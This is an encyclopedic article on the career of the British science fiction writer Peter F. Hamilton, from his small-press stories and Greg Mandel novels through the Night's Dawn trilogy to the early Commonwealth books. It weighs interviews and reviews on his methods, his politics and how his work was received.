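# Peter F. Hamilton: the career of a British space opera novelist

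## First stories and the Greg Mandel novels, 1987 to 1995

Peter F. Hamilton is a British science fiction writer, born in Oakham, in the English county of Rutland, on 2 March 1960. His first novel, *Mindstar Rising*, came out in 1993. According to Supercluster, an online magazine about spaceflight, he has written nearly thirty books. He is best known for space opera, large-scale adventure science fiction that usually involves many worlds, starships and wars.

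Before he turned to space opera, Hamilton published stories in the small press, the low-circulation magazines run by enthusiasts where many British writers of the 1980s first sold their work. His first three novels were detective thrillers about the near future of his own county. Pan, the paperback imprint of the company that became his main British publisher, published all three. The SF Encyclopedia's *Hamilton, Peter F* entry lists hardbacks from Macmillan, the same company's hardback imprint, from 1996 onwards.

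### Typewriter and slush pile

Hamilton began writing in 1987, when he was 27. The immediate reason, he told Hans Persson in an interview at ConFuse 96, a Swedish science fiction convention, was that his mother was very ill, and to help look after her he needed either a job just down the street or something he could do at home. He had read science fiction since his early teens in a market town where, as he put it, the action was two cattle markets a week, and he assumed "rather arrogantly" that he could do better than what he was reading. Two years later, in Locus' *Peter F. Hamilton* (1998), he retracted this, saying he had thought he could do it, not that he could do it better.

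Hamilton had little preparation for writing. He studied science at school until he was 18, dropped English at 16 because it didn't interest him, and never went to university. He learned about technology from *New Scientist*, aviation magazines and the local library. He got some of his confidence from *The Early Asimov*, a collection of Isaac Asimov's apprentice stories with an introduction to each. In it, Asimov recalled typing his first story as a teenager and handing it in at the offices of *Astounding*, then the leading American science fiction magazine. Hamilton reasoned that if Asimov could do that at 17, he could do it when he was ten years older. He bought a manual typewriter because he couldn't afford a word processor and would have no use for one if he couldn't write.

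Several magazines folded soon after accepting Hamilton's stories. *Fear*, a horror and fantasy magazine, lasted two more issues after printing him, and *Far Point* lasted about three. *The Gate* folded before it reached his story. *REM*, supposedly a quarterly, published only two issues in five years, and by 1995 it had still not run the work it had bought from him, which he wrote in 1988. By then Hamilton thought the stories dire, and he told Lovegrove (1995), in *From Rutland to the Universe*, that he would buy up every copy if *REM* ever printed them.

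Hamilton credited the small press with teaching him to write. Its editors sent back critiques with rejected stories, which for someone with no literary background was more valuable than a sale. *Interzone*, the main British science fiction magazine, did not buy anything from him until after his first novel appeared, though for three years he sent it a story roughly every two months. When he finally met the editor, David Pringle, at a convention, Pringle looked at his badge and greeted him as the best-known name on the slush pile, the magazine's stack of unsolicited manuscripts.

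Sources, including Hamilton himself, disagree about his first sale. According to the author biography on Hachette Book Group's *Peter F. Hamilton* page, he sold his first story to *Fear* in 1988, and the same line introduces a much later interview by Chitty, in *Peter F. Hamilton*. *Locus* also named *Fear* but dated the sale to 1989. Hamilton told Lovegrove in 1995 that his first sale was to *Dream*, a small-press magazine, and that *Fear* was "probably" his first professional one. The SF Encyclopedia dates the publication of "Bodywork" in *Dream* to September 1990 and "Deathday" in *Fear* to February 1991, but states that he made the *Fear* sale first. Author Wars' *Bodywork* listing, not the strongest of sources, describes the *Dream* issue as a 67-page A5 magazine priced at £1.75, with the story under the name P. F. Hamilton.

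The accounts of Hamilton's first sale conflict much less if acceptance is separated from printing, and small-press sales from professional ones. *Dream* printed him first. *Fear* was the first professional magazine to buy from him, and it may well have held "Deathday" for a year or more before printing it, so a publisher's biography that ignores the small press is not exactly wrong to call that story his first sale. It is still unclear which magazine accepted a story first, and in what year. Hamilton's account to Persson suggests it was *Dream*. He typed for about two years before selling anything to the small press, then bought a primitive Amstrad word processor, and only then began selling to "slightly more professional" magazines, including *Fear*. Counting from 1987, that puts the *Fear* sale in 1989 or later. The 1988 date in the publishers' biographies therefore looks a year too early,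 though nobody seems to have produced a dated letter that would settle it.

### How Pan came to ask for *Mindstar Rising*

*Fear* asked each contributor for about five lines about themselves. Hamilton ran out of things to say and added that he was writing a novel. An editor at Pan read "Deathday" and the note under it, and wrote asking to see the manuscript. Hamilton posted it, and about three months later he had a contract. He said that when he told this story to other authors at conventions, he didn't at first understand why they gave him black looks.

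Hamilton dated Pan's letter to late 1990, which is hard to reconcile with a story in the February 1991 issue. Magazines often go on sale weeks before their cover month, so a letter in December is just possible. Otherwise, he misremembered the date by a month or two.

The book took two years to appear. Pan sent back a list of comments, and Hamilton rewrote the first eighty pages, which hadn't worked, and touched up the rest. In 1996 he still called it the biggest rewrite he had ever done. The novel also went through four editors. Cathy Gale bought it. Hamilton thought her replacement was Martin Fletcher, who wrote once to introduce himself and praise the manuscript, and again a year later to say he was leaving. Hamilton never met the third editor. The fourth, Simon Spanton, got the book out, but Hamilton was already looking for another publisher before it appeared.

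Hamilton had also sent a rough draft of the novel to an agent shortly before "Deathday" appeared. She replied after Pan had already bought the book, telling him that it was far too parochial and would never sell. He was tempted to send her a copy of the contract. Branscombe (1997) reported a slightly different version in the magazine *SFX*, in which several people warned him off "Rutland SF" before the sale, but both versions include the agent and the word "parochial". Hamilton's explanation was that nobody would have questioned a setting in Los Angeles or London, but people don't associate the English countryside with the future.

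The agent was also wrong about America. Tor Books, a New York science fiction publisher, bought all three novels and published *Mindstar Rising* there in August 1996. The American editor asked only for five or six paragraphs on what had become of the United States. Hamilton wrote them, and told his Swedish audience that the request was the real parochialism.

### The flooded county

In the Mandel books, Rutland has palm trees and a coast. Hamilton used a map to work out where the coast would be. Peterborough, the nearest city of any size, has always expanded west on to higher ground, and its eastern side roughly follows a contour line. If the sea rose by about two metres, it would cover the Fens, the flat drained farmland to the east, and stop at the edge of the city. He didn't think this far-fetched, since the Fens had been salt marsh three thousand years ago. He also looked up what would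 grow in the warmer climate. Broad-leaved trees would mostly die, while pines would survive but produce no seedlings because, as he understood it, their cones need cold to germinate. For crops, he used what farmers grow in Florida, so sugar cane replaces sugar beet.

England has also just emerged from a decade under the People's Socialist Party, or PSP, a far-left dictatorship. Greg Mandel fought in a second Gulf War and served in the Mindstar Battalion, a unit of psychic soldiers. The army gave him a gland whose secretions bring empathy, truthsense and hunch, according to the Kirkus Reviews review of *Mindstar Rising*. He can feel that a suspect is lying, but he can't read the thought. This limit is useful to a detective writer because Mandel still has to work out what the lie is about.

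Mandel's chief client is Event Horizon, a family company with factories in orbit, which the young Julia Evans inherits from her grandfather Philip. The company introduces the gigaconductor, a near-perfect battery, which Hamilton used to explain to Persson what he thought most science fiction got wrong. Much of the world's industry exists to extract and deliver energy, and he estimated that fusion power combined with a perfect battery would eliminate a third of that industry. This would be good for humanity but dreadful for the people who lost their jobs, and he thought a writer who introduces such a device has to ask what they do next.

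Reviewers called the novels cyberpunk, the 1980s style of science fiction about hackers, computer networks and ruthless corporations, whose best-known author is William Gibson. Publishers Weekly compared *Mindstar Rising* to "a collaboration between William Gibson and Ian Fleming", the creator of James Bond. Hamilton admitted borrowing Gibson's habit of scattering brand names about, but he didn't accept the label. He complained that cyberpunk was just people sitting at home typing, always fighting some corporation. In his novels, the corporation Event Horizon is on the heroes' side. He modelled it on the British mill owners of the industrial revolution, who owned the town as well as the mill and had to look after the people in it, and he said its decency depended entirely on Julia, the woman in charge. When Persson called her a very good character, Hamilton pointed out that she steals high-powered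 explosive devices from the Americans.

Mandel is very good at solving puzzles, so Hamilton felt he had to give him a different kind in each novel. Hamilton describes *Mindstar Rising* as a corporate thriller. Somebody is sabotaging Event Horizon's orbital factories, and after Philip Evans dies, somebody attacks the stored copy of his personality that the company keeps running. A financier, Kendric di Girolamo, and the PSP's deposed dictator, Leopold Armstrong, are behind the trouble.

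*A Quantum Murder* (1994) is a country-house whodunnit. A killer butchers the physicist Edward Kitchener in his mansion, and the prime suspects, according to the Publishers Weekly review, are the students who idolise him. Kitchener also had contracts with Event Horizon, which supplies a business motive. The science fiction is part of the solution as well as the setting. According to Pan Macmillan's synopsis, Mandel follows leads into a past that, if Kitchener's theories hold, might never have happened.

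*The Nano Flower* (1995) jumps ahead fifteen years. SFcrowsnest's review of *The Mandel Files Volume 2* gives the date as 2047 and Mandel's age as 52; he has retired to farm. According to Penguin Random House, Julia's husband Royan, a brilliant hacker, vanishes, and a business rival starts boasting of an incredible new technology. The trail leads to an alien, and Julia must make a decision on behalf of the whole human race. Hamilton called the novel "the science fiction book" and thought the alien a gamble in a detective series. The gamble worked for the Kirkus Reviews critic (1997), who thought the trilogy fine and this volume "in a class by itself". Another reviewer complained that the noise of loose ends being tied up in the last chapter grew deafening, and Hamilton agreed.

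Hamilton had meant to write only two Mandel novels. He had finished *Mindstar Rising* and had a very rough draft of *The Nano Flower* when he read a one-page article on quantum cosmology in *New Scientist*. He knew Mandel's world so well by then that he had the entire plot of *A Quantum Murder* within a day. He wrote it third, but it was published second because it is set between the other two, only a couple of years after *Mindstar Rising*. To connect the books, he added Nicholas Beswick, a young scientist from *A Quantum Murder*, to *The Nano Flower*.

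Characters in the Greg Mandel novels carry a cybofax, a pocket-sized, voice-operated computer and video telephone. Hamilton thought it up in 1990 for a world about forty years in the future. Six years later, he looked at the laptops around him and decided he hadn't extrapolated far enough.

### "Imperial resonances"

British reviewers disliked the politics of these books, in which socialists have ruined the country and an heiress is restoring it, and Hamilton gained a reputation as a right-wing writer. The review that annoyed him most was of *A Quantum Murder*. He told Lovegrove that it opened by reporting that others had accused him of being right-wing, which raised the charge without the reviewer having to make it, and then found "imperial resonances" in the name Kitchener, which the murdered physicist shares with a famous general of the British Empire. He also told Persson that the reviewer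 was a woman and that he thought the British Science Fiction Association had published the review. It was probably Barbara Davies's review in the association's magazine, *Vector*, in June/July 1994. Hamilton was quoting from memory, though, and his wording changed. In 1995 he said the review reported that he had been "accused" of being right-wing, and a year later he said "described".

Hamilton said of the name that he picks surnames from the telephone directory and spaces them through the alphabet so that readers won't mix them up, and K was free. He gave several answers to the larger charge, which don't entirely fit together. He told *Locus* that the socialists were the villains "purely because of plot", since the ending depends on which party nationalised what. He told the audience at ConFuse that the PSP was a joke, the sort of party you would join if the communists had thrown you out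 for being too extreme. But he also told Branscombe that the book was a comment on the extremism of Britain when he conceived it, with Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives and Neil Kinnock's Labour Party far apart. This is hard to reconcile with what he told *Locus*, but it seems the better explanation, and it is compatible with his not promoting any party's views.

Hamilton partly conceded the criticism of one scene in *A Quantum Murder*, in which Julia attends a foundation-laying ceremony and a workman thanks her for giving them all jobs. He agreed that, taken at face value, this was noblesse oblige. He had wanted to show that even in a very advanced economy some people will never master the technology, that there will still be carpenters and bricklayers, and that somebody has to provide work for them. He argued that this is hardly a right-wing concern, but called the execution "very, very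 crude" and a young writer's mistake. His idea still leaves the workers dependent on a benevolent employer, which was presumably what had bothered the critics.

In *The Nano Flower* Julia decides that the British economy has reached saturation and it is time to consolidate. Lovegrove joked that critics would take this for an apology. Hamilton replied that he had written the book second, before *Mindstar Rising* was published and so before anyone had complained. His answer holds for the plan of the novel but is weaker for the finished text, since by his own description he had only a very rough draft at that stage. The change did not convince everybody. *The Nano Flower, Peter F Hamilton*, a later review on the blog It Doesn't Have To Be Right…, recalls his early 1990s reputation as a Conservative voter who revered Thatcher, and finds all of it in this third volume. The quarrel did him little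 harm with British fans. *The Nano Flower* was a finalist for the British Science Fiction Association's novel award, as sfadb's *Peter F Hamilton Chronology* records, and his story "Spare Capacity" had been a finalist in the short fiction category two years before.

### Side projects

*Interzone* finally published Hamilton in August 1994, when it ran "Eat Reecebread", which he wrote with the novelist Graham Joyce. Each of them had a story that didn't work, so they swapped, agreeing to make whatever changes were necessary without regard for the other's feelings. They sent the manuscripts back and forth, a process they called "ideas football", until both had doubled in length. "Eat Reecebread" won the magazine's readers' poll and was shortlisted for the James Tiptree Jr Award, which honours science fiction about gender. Hamilton approved of this kind of collaboration but objected to "sharecropping",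 in which writers produce stories for a setting that belongs to a better-known writer. He considered it a cop-out that took shelf space from newcomers.

By May 1995 Hamilton had also submitted proposals for computer games and television. Sony liked his game ideas but then moved offices, which put everything on hold. He didn't play computer games, and his own computer had only a word processor on it, but when the staff sat him down to play the shooting game *Doom*, he didn't want to leave.

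The television plan began when Diverse Productions asked publishers what science fiction they had. Pan put Hamilton forward, and he and the screenwriter Adrian Hodges were to draw up a Mandel proposal for ITV or the BBC. Nobody could film actors driving past palm trees in Rutland, so super-storms became the sign of global warming instead. John Major and Tony Blair led the main parties by then, and Hamilton could not tell them apart, so he replaced the PSP dictatorship with the collapse of a federal Europe. He kept the Mindstar Brigade and Event Horizon. A series would have given readers more of Mandel without Hamilton having to write it. Pan wanted more Mandel books, but he was already deep in a space opera, and he has returned to the detective in print only once, in the novella "The Suspect Genome".

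## Night's Dawn and the move to space opera, 1996 to 2002

Hamilton turned down Pan's request for more Mandel novels because, he told Persson, writing them would have left him stuck as "the Greg Mandel author". He was also running out of cases, since Mandel's powers made it hard to find problems he couldn't solve and, as Hamilton explained to Lovegrove, each one Mandel solved left fewer believable ones for the next book. He still left open a return to the detective, joking in 1995 that if his new trilogy failed totally, he would be back in two years to say he had always wanted to do a fourth Mandel book.

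The new trilogy was space opera, which Hamilton had loved since he was 13, when he read E. E. "Doc" Smith's Lensman novels about a war across galaxies. He did not intend to reread them, because he was sure they would not hold up. He thought space opera had been ignored for years, though not exactly looked down on, while science fiction moved on to cyberpunk. At ConFuse an audience member pointed out that Colin Greenland and Iain Banks were also writing it, and that Banks had done so for a long time, so "ignored" may be a little too strong. Hamilton said "We didn't plan this" and put the coincidence down to age. He, Greenland and Stephen Baxter were much the same age, with Banks a bit older, and they had the same influences.

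Hamilton also counted Baxter, Eric Brown and Paul McAuley as part of his generation because they had come up through *Interzone*, though the magazine had rejected many of his own stories. In a 1999 interview titled *The Naked God* (Howe, 2013), he said that space opera seemed to be back in vogue by the time he finished the trilogy.

### The Confederation and the dead

The Night's Dawn trilogy consists of *The Reality Dysfunction* (1996), *The Neutronium Alchemist* (1997) and *The Naked God* (1999), and totals about 1.2 million words. It is set about 600 years from now in the Confederation, a society of about 800 colonised planets.

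The Confederation's people are either Adamists or Edenists. Edenists are genetically engineered, live in space and communicate telepathically with sentient starships, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Naked God*. Fantasy Literature's *The Reality Dysfunction by Peter F. Hamilton* accurately describes Adamists as regular humans whose technology has advanced. They mostly do without the Edenists' living machinery, but the Kirkus review's claim that they reject technology can't be right, since the Adamist hero, Joshua Calvert, captains a starship.

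That machinery depends on affinity, a telepathy-like bond that links people to one another and to their ships, habitats and machines. Hamilton had already used affinity in short stories, and in *Interview with Peter F Hamilton* (1999) he told TC how he had worked out its consequences. He reasoned that a culture with such a bond would base its technology on biology. It could put a living habitat in orbit if the habitat had enough energy, which he decided a planet's magnetic field would supply. If people could grow a habitat, they could also grow a spaceship. When TC asked whether he had wanted living ships so that the dead could possess them, Hamilton said no, Edenism had to have them to make sense. The ships, called voidhawks, grow from eggs, and one of the trilogy's best-loved scenes is a voidhawk's death. *10 Reasons to Read and Love Peter F. Hamilton* (2014), an appreciation on the publisher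 Tor's website, describes how other ships escort the old one into Saturn's atmosphere, where it mates with them in a last flight and leaves several infant ships behind.

Hamilton drew the Confederation's politics from the television news. He was making notes during the war in Bosnia, and he told Branscombe that the nightly reports made him cynical enough to invent "ethnic streaming", which gives each group its own planet because it won't live peacefully beside its neighbours. He told TC that this was a short-term solution that lets people escape the past without settling anything. By then he was also thinking of Scotland's new parliament and the Welsh assembly.

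The dead threaten all this. Souls trapped in a "beyond" return, torture living people until they break, and take over their bodies. The possessed can then reshape matter by willing it. The SF Encyclopedia rates their powers as equal to the Confederation's advanced hand-weapons. Hamilton described the mixture to Branscombe as the supernatural against superscience, and he meant the horror scenes to be horrible.

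The first volume opens on Lalonde, a muddy frontier planet where colonists use convicts as forced labour. Calvert goes there to buy wood. Something tears an opening to the beyond, and possession spreads from the settlements to the starships. Readers complained to Hamilton that the book ended on a cliffhanger. In the second volume whole planets fall, and the gangster Al Capone, back from the dead, organises the possessed into a military power. Everyone hunts for Alkad Mzu, the scientist who designed the Alchemist, a weapon that can blow up a sun or put it out.

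By the third volume the fighting has spread to Earth, where Quinn Dexter, a Satanist who began as a convict on Lalonde, is destroying the domed cities. The Kingdom of Kulu and its old rivals the Edenists join forces to retake a single peninsula, Mortonridge, and the campaign becomes the kind of land war nobody has fought for centuries. Calvert and the Edenist captain Syrinx fly to the far side of the Orion Nebula to look for the Sleeping God, which an alien species believes can end the crisis.

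Hamilton also drew on current events for the war. He told Persson he wanted intelligent characters who know a military action will kill many but, for political reasons, can't refuse it. His examples were the Falklands and the Gulf War, which he thought had begun years before sanctions could work.

### Building a book from the threat outwards

Hamilton told Howe that Night's Dawn began with a single idea, the possessed. His method for developing such an idea has hardly changed since. Power Is a State of Mind's *Meeting Peter F Hamilton Again! Part 1* (2024) reports that he told an audience in a Manchester bookshop that year that he thinks of the threat and then asks what kind of civilisation could withstand it. He joked, as he had to Branscombe in 1997, about aliens who come for our gold and our women. A rich interstellar society would defeat such invaders, but the returned dead of Night's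 Dawn would overrun a single planet too quickly to leave much of a story. Hamilton therefore needed hundreds of planets, an industrialised solar system and a navy, so that either side could win the war.

Hamilton spent three or four months building the Confederation and its history, and wrote almost a book's worth of notes on planets and people. He considered energy when designing the habitats and their magnetic fields, as he had with the gigaconductor. Children in the trilogy have knowledge imprinted directly and don't need lessons, so he sends them to day centres to play together and learn to get on with others. He admitted to two cheats. He used some nanotechnology without following it through, because a world where it fully worked would be almost impossible to describe, and he made the future grittier than he expects it to be because that is more interesting.

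Hamilton creates his characters after the world. He told Howe that they are a mixture of what the story needs and people or traits he has come across. He then writes a more detailed outline to check that the story holds together in its setting, and he won't start the novel until he knows how it ends. He told Persson he envied writers who can begin without an ending, but three years later he wasn't sure whether he envied or pitied them.

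Hamilton has described this order slightly differently at different times. "The world comes first," he told Sarner in *Ask a Prophet*, but in Manchester he said the story does. The two answers are consistent if "story" means the threat and the reason for it, since the people come later in both versions. His preparation has become longer. He told Sci-Fi Bulletin that it typically takes six months, and *The Write Place*, a podcast he appeared on in 2026, gives the same figure for a major series.

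Hamilton writes linearly. He spends the morning revising what he wrote the day before, gets back to where he left off by the afternoon, and then writes new material into the night. He doesn't produce successive drafts, which he regards as a relic of the typewriter. Working this way, he took 18 to 20 months to write each of the first two volumes of Night's Dawn, and six and a half years to write the whole trilogy.

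The books are long partly because the threat is so large. Of something that can endanger 800 planets, Hamilton told Lovegrove, "you cannot describe it in 250 pages". He could have done it in 250 with only a hero and a villain, but he didn't think that was fair. Accounts of the Battle of Britain follow the pilots, and he wanted to know about the Londoners below. The trilogy therefore includes farmers, colonists and people like Louise Kavanagh, his favourite character, a landowner's daughter from the pastoral planet Norfolk. She doesn't question how her world treats women until the possessed drive her off it.

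The trilogy also grew as Hamilton wrote it, because his outlines fix the sequence of events but not what happens on each page. He expected *The Reality Dysfunction* to come to about 750 pages, but he kept exploring people he had planned as minor characters, and it finished at 950, even after he and his editor had cut about 35,000 words. The other two volumes then had to match it. He had also given up the Mandel books' rule of one viewpoint per chapter, which let him add passages of history that he called "data-dumps" and cut between so many characters that the second volume needed a cast list.

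Hamilton's detailed outline seems to have encouraged him to digress, because with it he could follow a minor character for fifty pages without losing track of the plot.

### What readers made of the length and the ending

Many readers were happy with the books' length. *The Reality Dysfunction* (atcampbell, 1998) describes a discussion by an American reading group that had never tackled anything so long. None of its eight members had any trouble finishing, and one said "this is what space opera should be!" Publishers Weekly's review, *The Reality Dysfunction*, praised the 909-page reissue for its "relative economy of language", which brings each culture to life in a few strong images. In SFBook's review, *The Naked God*, the reviewer was dismayed by a volume weighing 1.5 kilograms, then relieved that Hamilton kept up the pace and delivered.

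The most hostile account is Fantasy Literature's *The Naked God by Peter F. Hamilton*. Its reviewer listened to the audiobooks and said it was like being "stuck in a room for 130 hours with 40 people I despise". She thought the story would fit into 13 hours, couldn't accept ghosts in a space opera, and objected to the appraising way every female character is described. The review Hamilton remembered best came from an Amazon reader, who called the work "perverted trash" that somebody must have written in jail.

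Critics who liked the trilogy also found padding in it. The Wertzone's *The Naked God by Peter F. Hamilton* (2009) gave the last volume four stars but called it the weakest of the three. It objected that Louise checks into a hotel and has neural implants fitted just when the book should be gathering speed, while the search for the Sleeping God, which ought to dominate, gets too little room. The SF Encyclopedia makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the detail is sometimes "so sketchy as to seem exiguous", though it also finds the scale and "romping good humour" unassailable. Both criticisms can be true, since a novel can follow many characters in great detail and still describe some of its settings thinly.

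The ending caused most of the argument. Calvert finds the Sleeping God, which briefly gives him godlike powers that he uses to stop the war. Fantasy Literature's reviewer called this a "classic (and pretty literal) deus ex machina" and thought Hamilton had rushed the ending because he didn't know how to finish. *The Night's Dawn Trilogy, Peter F. Hamilton*, a favourable review on Christian Sauvé's website, uses the same term but calls the result "not unsatisfying".

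Hamilton told TC that he had always intended that ending, which fits everything else he has said about how he plans. In his view, the third volume lays out the options. Norfolk under the possessed is not a bad place to live, total war at Mortonridge partly works but nobody wants it, and on Earth Dexter and the secret rulers reach only a stalemate. Somebody then has to choose. The choice gives humanity only a respite, because people will still die and have to face what comes after.

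A commenter on The Wertzone's review argues that the ending isn't a deus ex machina, because Hamilton introduces the possible solution about three-quarters of the way through the first volume, develops it in the second and sends his heroes after it in the third, and because the billions of dead stay dead. By the definition of the term, this is surely right, and the charge that he improvised is unfounded. The Wertzone's own objection is harder to answer. Hamilton thought of the trilogy as Calvert's progress from a man you would avoid in a bar to one fit to make the decision, but in the last volume Calvert is one of dozens of viewpoint characters, so his sudden importance jars.

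### Six American paperbacks

In Britain, Macmillan published all three volumes in hardback, with covers by Jim Burns. Hamilton thought it was a very big step for his publisher to buy such a long book as the first of three. The American publisher, Warner Aspect, was more cautious and split *The Reality Dysfunction* into two paperbacks, *Emergence* and *Expansion*, in 1997. *The Neutronium Alchemist* became *Consolidation* and *Conflict* the following year, and the Science Fiction Book Club then sold each pair as a single hardback. *The Naked God* appeared whole in America in January 2000, as a 992-page hardback, and Warner later split it into *Flight* and *Faith*. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer supposed that readers who had collected all the earlier paperbacks wouldn't want to wait for another, and warned everyone else not to try the book because they had already missed more than two thousand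 pages.

As a rest between the second and third volumes, Hamilton published *A Second Chance at Eden*, a collection of stories from the Confederation's past. The hardback's copyright page reads "First published 1998 by Macmillan", according to Author Wars' listing, and Persson's web page on Hamilton's books, which he compiled at the time, gives the month as October. The SF Encyclopedia's date of 2004 is wrong. Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures* dates the American edition to January 1999.

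The stories are set between 2070 and 2586, and Hamilton revised the older ones to fit the trilogy's history. They include "Deathday", the story that had led Pan to write to him, and "Sonnie's Edge", about fights between affinity-controlled beasts in a half-ruined London, which Netflix later animated. The new title novella is a murder mystery about how Edenism began. A reviewer on Dragonmount, a fantasy website, thought Hamilton was at least as good at this length as in his epics, and traced the whole trilogy to one of the early stories, "Candy Buds". Affinity probably does come from that story, but Hamilton has said that the trilogy's plot came from the possessed.

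### The Mandel novella and the shorter books

"The Suspect Genome" appeared in *Interzone* in June 2000 and won the British Science Fiction Association's short fiction award for that year, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *British SF Association Awards 2001*. Hamilton beat writers including Eric Brown.

"The Suspect Genome" is very probably the Mandel story that Hamilton had been mentioning for years. He told Persson in 1996 that he had notes for a mystery novella, and told Branscombe in 1997 that he had "a little whodunnit novella on file". Both times he placed it just after *A Quantum Murder*. A reader's summary on Goodreads says "The Suspect Genome" is about a crooked property speculator and a psychic's investigation of a soap star's murder. That closely matches *Family Matters*, a Mandel ebook that Pan Macmillan published in 2014, in which the police arrest a shady businessman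 for killing a local celebrity. Fantastic Fiction, a bibliographic website, lists *Family Matters* directly after *A Quantum Murder*. Hamilton doesn't seem to have confirmed the connection. Pan Macmillan traces the ebook to a limited edition of *Mindstar Rising* without mentioning *Interzone*, but the kind of story, the length and the place in the series all match.

*Watching Trees Grow* (2000), a novella from the small publisher PS Publishing, is another murder mystery. It is set in an alternate history where careful breeding has given some families very long lives, so an investigator can keep a case open and rule out suspects one by one as forensic science improves.

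Hamilton had promised Persson that his books would rapidly get thinner after the trilogy, and said his ideal was about 300 pages, the length of *A Quantum Murder*, but the American edition of *Fallen Dragon* (2001) has 640. In 1999, when he was already making notes for it, he described it to Howe as the story of a platoon in a pointless war who come across something unexpected. In the finished novel, the soldiers work for Zantiu-Braun, a corporation that strips unprofitable colony worlds of their assets, and the colonists resist with the help of alien technology. The corporation turns to plunder because interstellar travel, so easy in the Confederation, is ruinously expensive here. A Publishers Weekly review ranks the novel among his best and likens it to *Starship Troopers*, Robert Heinlein's novel of infantry in space, "as if written by Charles Dickens". According to sfadb, it also reached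 the shortlist for the Arthur C. Clarke Award, a juried British prize.

*Misspent Youth* (2002), which Hamilton later made a loose prequel to his Commonwealth novels, is shorter, at about 400 pages. A celebrity in near-future Britain receives rejuvenation treatment and finds that the wisdom of age can't control a young man's hormones. Hamilton may have started the book years earlier. In 1996 he mentioned a half-written novel about rejuvenation that constantly needed updating because he couldn't keep up with the genetics. *Misspent Youth* was not a success with critics. The SF Encyclopedia calls it "relatively weak", and Publishers Weekly thought it below his usual standard.

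## The Commonwealth novels and the Del Rey years, 2004 to 2016

*Pandora's Star* (2004) takes place about 340 years after *Misspent Youth*. The treatment that gave one celebrity his youth back in the earlier book is now available to almost everybody, and people have settled more than six hundred planets. Hamilton set seven novels in this society, the Intersolar Commonwealth: *Pandora's Star* and its second half, *Judas Unchained* (2005), the Void trilogy (2007 to 2010), and two books about aliens called the Fallers (2014 and 2016).

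### Planets joined by railway

*Pandora's Star* opens in 2050. The first astronauts on Mars have just raised their flag when Nigel Sheldon interrupts them in a home-made space suit. His air hose runs back through a wormhole, a short cut between distant points in space, to a college physics laboratory on Earth. He and Ozzie Isaacs have invented the wormhole generator, which makes the astronauts' profession obsolete. In Penguin Random House's *Author Q&A*, an interview with his American publisher Del Rey, Hamilton said that wormholes are mathematically possible but that holding one open would take "exotic" matter, which he didn't expect anyone to invent in the near or even the medium future.

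By 2380 ordinary trains run through the wormholes. A passenger can change at Grand Central Station in New York and be on another planet fifteen minutes later (Cooper, 2024, *Author Peter F. Hamilton on Building a Universe for Future Humans*). Their patents and their railway, Compression Space Transport (CST), have made Sheldon and Isaacs the richest men in the Commonwealth.

Because freight is so cheap, planets can specialise. Heavy industry has moved to a group of worlds called the Big15. According to Reboil's *Pandora's Star*, a set of reader's notes on a wiki, CST set up one of them, Augusta, with few environmental laws. With heavy industry elsewhere, other places can have stricter rules, and the residents of Randtown, a small tourist resort, protest against a naval station because its nuclear power units break theirs. A consortium of rich families has bought a planet to live on. Nobody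 has bothered to develop faster-than-light starships, since the trains go everywhere people want to go.

A Senate governs the Commonwealth alongside the Dynasties, its richest families. One of them, the Halgarths, built an industry on force fields derived from a crashed alien ship. CST also has power, because it can isolate a planet by closing its wormhole, as it did when religious and nationalist factions started a civil war on one world. Searches at the gateways could stop smuggling, but the detective Paula Myo has to lobby for years to have cargo for the remote planet Far Away inspected. An assassin kills the senator who finally pushes the inspections through.

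### Living more than once

Rejuvenation deals only with old age, so an implant called a "memorycell" guards against sudden death by recording its owner's life. If the body dies, a clinic grows a clone and loads the memories into it, a process the Commonwealth calls re-life. If the memorycell is lost too, the clinic uses an older stored copy, and the person wakes up with a gap in their memory. All The Tropes' *Commonwealth Saga*, a page on a fan-written wiki, notes that people old enough to remember ordinary mortality aren't convinced by this second method and regard the result as a clone with somebody's old memories.

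Hamilton shows the consequences for crime as well as medicine. A revived murder victim can talk to the police but has no memory of the murder, and a murderer can have the memory of the crime removed. A terrorist attack on a railway station kills 480 people, but only about a third of them, children too young for the implant, die permanently.

Long life also changes marriage and politics. Kara.Reviews' *Pandora's Star* points out that marriages are much less permanent and that people in their first lifetime are considered emotionally immature. The vice-president has been in politics for 180 years. Fortunes don't pass to heirs, because the people who made them don't die. Sheldon is more than a thousand years old by the end of the series, and in a later novel he regrets holding on to so much for so long.

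Despite all this, a visitor from today would recognise the Commonwealth. Cooper compares its Big15 worlds to large western cities, and Hamilton told Del Rey that the Commonwealth was "a loose extrapolation of current society". He expects real life extension, however, to change people much more. He told SFFWorld in 2007 that humans were "not psychologically adjusted" to living for more than a century, and told Cooper in 2024 that much longer lives would completely change our outlook and cure us of short-term planning. The two views are compatible if the Commonwealth is familiar because the people who shaped it are still in charge, but that is a less hopeful picture than the one he gave Cooper.

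### The Prime and the Starflyer

The story begins when an astronomer, Dudley Bose, watches a star vanish more than a thousand light years from Earth. Something has instantly enclosed it and its neighbour in force fields. No wormhole reaches that far, so the Commonwealth builds its first faster-than-light ship, the *Second Chance*, and gives the command to Wilson Kime, one of the astronauts Sheldon upstaged on Mars. When the ship arrives, the barrier around the first star, Dyson Alpha, comes down.

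The barrier was a prison for the Primes, a species with two forms. "Motiles" are little more than animals, and "immotiles" are rooted thinking creatures that form when four or more motiles merge. An immotile controls its motiles by direct nerve contact or by radio, and extends itself by growing more immotiles and linking with them. One of them, MorningLightMountain, captures Bose, learns about wormholes and the Commonwealth, and exterminates all its rivals. The enemy is then a single mind in billions of bodies, and it can't feel safe while anything else is alive. Kara.Reviews thought Hamilton showed real skill here, because very few writers can invent an odd way of thinking, which is much harder than inventing an odd-looking alien.

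The invasion comes through wormholes, and the Commonwealth loses twenty-three planets. It has almost no warships because it never needed them, so Sheldon uses the wormholes of CST's railway against the invader's. To defend one industrial world, he diverts the output of the Moon's solar arrays, which causes blackouts all over Earth.

The second plot concerns the crashed ship on Far Away. Bradley Johansson, leader of the Guardians of Selfhood, believes that its passenger, the Starflyer, survived and now controls people in the government. Hamilton, avoiding spoilers, told Penguin Random House that everyone else considers the Guardians "conspiracy theorist nutters". They are also terrorists, and their arms buyer, Adam Elvin, is the socialist who carried out the station bombing. But they are right about the Starflyer, which comes from a colony of Primes that had grown apart from the parent race.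 It secretly paid for Bose's observations and arranged for the barrier to fail, so that humans and Primes would destroy each other. Elvin is therefore on the winning side, unlike the socialist villains of the Mandel books, whom some readers had objected to.

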